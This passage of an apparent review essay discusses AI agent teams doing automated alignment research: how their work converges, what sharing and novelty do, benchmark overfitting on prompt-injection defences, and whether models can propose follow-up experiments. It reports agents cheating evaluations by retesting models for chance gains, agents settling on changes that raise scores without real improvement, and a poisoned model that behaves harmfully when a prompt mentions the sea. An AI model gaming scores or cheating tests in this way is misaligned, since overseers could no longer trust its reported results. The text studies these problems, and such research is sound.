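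Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, provide evidence that agents can converge without much contact. They gave four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 the general task of turning a small base model into a capable assistant. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of reasoning examples, from a pool of 447 datasets, as their main source of training data. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents could read one another's files, but none had yet written notes for the others or used another agent's model.

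Sharing became common only after almost 16 hours, when the operator first told the agents that the team's joint result would count. One agent had found a way to stop its model from falling into repetitive loops, and within hours the other three were using it. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents. After 104 hours, the team's model slightly outscored the official version that the base model's developer had released. The agents had converged on their data before they shared much, and sharing then seems to have helped them improve it, but there was no team without sharing to compare them with.

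The August study did include such a team. The table gives the share of the sycophancy gap closed after 150 methods, with different parts of the set-up removed.

| Set-up | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything available | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but with a saved survey | 29.4% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points, but cutting off the internet while keeping a survey raised it by about as much, for no obvious reason. Each row of the table comes from a single run, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that scores from repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than this. At most, the table is weak evidence that agents benefit from seeing one another's results.

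How agents share findings may matter too. In April's development runs, agents did best when the software copied all the findings into each agent's sandbox for it to browse, rather than when agents had to search a database. Browsing helps agents find relevant results they wouldn't have known to look for. Copying everything also gives every agent the same material, which could make their ideas more alike, but Wen and colleagues don't report the effect on variety.

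### Does variety pay?

In the August runs, scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or fell slightly, so variety and performance were not closely linked. Agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner take as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive part. But variety was only slightly higher in that phase than later, so the early gains may have come from making the easiest improvements first.

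The researchers also tried forcing agents to be original. For sycophancy and power seeking, agents could train a model only if a judge with web search rated the proposed method surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively.

This filter is a form of selection before testing. With it, the main score improved on sycophancy and stayed about the same on power seeking. The methods were then tested with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The experiment shows that agents can find unusual methods that work, but with only one filtered run per failure, it doesn't show that originality helps in general.

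Agents may also give up on new approaches too early. In the *Athanor* experiment, one agent noticed after 36 hours that all of the team's models depended on the same data, so it trained a new one on different data. The new model scored about 55, while the team's best scored about 62, and combining the two lowered the score on logic puzzles. The agent dropped the new model after one round of experiments. The comparison was unfair because four agents had already spent a day and a half improving the main approach. A designer could set aside time to develop new approaches before comparing them with the best existing one.

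Separate runs can also diverge without being assigned different directions. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight runs with the same model, task and starting point that got stuck for long stretches at very different scores. Most later attempts in each run stayed close to its earlier ones. If early choices have such lasting effects, a group should divide its time among several independent runs instead of giving it all to one, even if every run uses the same model.

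### When the score misleads

How well an experiment can critique an idea depends on its measurements. To test this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave one team a single benchmark to improve for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap; the negative result means the model became worse. Three larger teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem.

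*Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes how agents in automated research loops may settle on a narrow set of changes because those changes reliably raise the score, even when the system hasn't improved. A lack of variety can therefore come from a bad measure as well as from a repetitive generator.

Even with several benchmarks, the model with the highest score may not be the safest. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the Petri audit as the top-scoring method. The check on general abilities also missed some damage. All ten reported methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points, but these drops were too small to meet the check's threshold for clear evidence of harm.

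Cheating was less of a problem than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly for retesting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. But the monitor might have missed agents that tried harder to hide their cheating.

Neither study varied the timing of critique. In both, agents usually saw the results of one idea before choosing the next. August's short training runs would make a comparison practical. Given the same number of runs, one team could test its methods one at a time, while another planned ten at once and saw the results only after testing them all.

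### Questions without a quick score

Both studies used problems on which a program can score an idea within hours. Such problems include some work on deception, such as training a small model to stop contradicting what it knows under pressure, but not whether a future model would hide its intentions for months or what should count as an intention. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that agents have nothing to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days.

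*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing safety research with undetected systematic errors, even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. For example, someone has to judge what a good result on a deception benchmark implies about a model's behaviour after release, and no score settles that question. An agent can also combine many sound experiments into an unsound conclusion. One proposed remedy is to break such judgements into smaller parts that people can check, but the paper describes this as an unsolved problem.

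For these questions, agents have to rely on judges to choose what to study, and the best model on TASTE agreed with safety researchers who were confident in their judgments only 60% of the time. Experiments can still help if agents choose the right ones. A first result usually needs several follow-up experiments, such as controls that rule out a boring explanation.

Safety researchers have tested whether models can propose these follow-ups. They took four AI safety papers from 2026, kept the main finding of each and removed the other experiments. Seven models then proposed between 4 and 64 experiments per paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal matched a removed experiment.

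The results varied more between papers than between models. With 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight missing experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. Models found more of the missing experiments when they made more proposals. On a paper with 12 missing experiments, GPT-5.5 found an average of 2.5 with four proposals and 8.8 with 64. But a group that received 64 proposals would still have to choose which to run.

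The hardest paper was about models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. These models seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned the sea. The five experiments that no model proposed were about inoculation prompting, which means openly requesting bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Even when the researchers revealed one of these experiments, the models proposed the most closely related one in only about a quarter of runs, and never proposed two of the others.

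The test covered only four papers, and it measured whether models would make the same choices as the original researchers, not whether the models' experiments were good. GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the data so that the fish recipes were harmless and the others poisonous, which would help show whether the effect depended on fish in particular. The experiment earned no credit because it didn't match any of the missing ones, but it might have been worth running.
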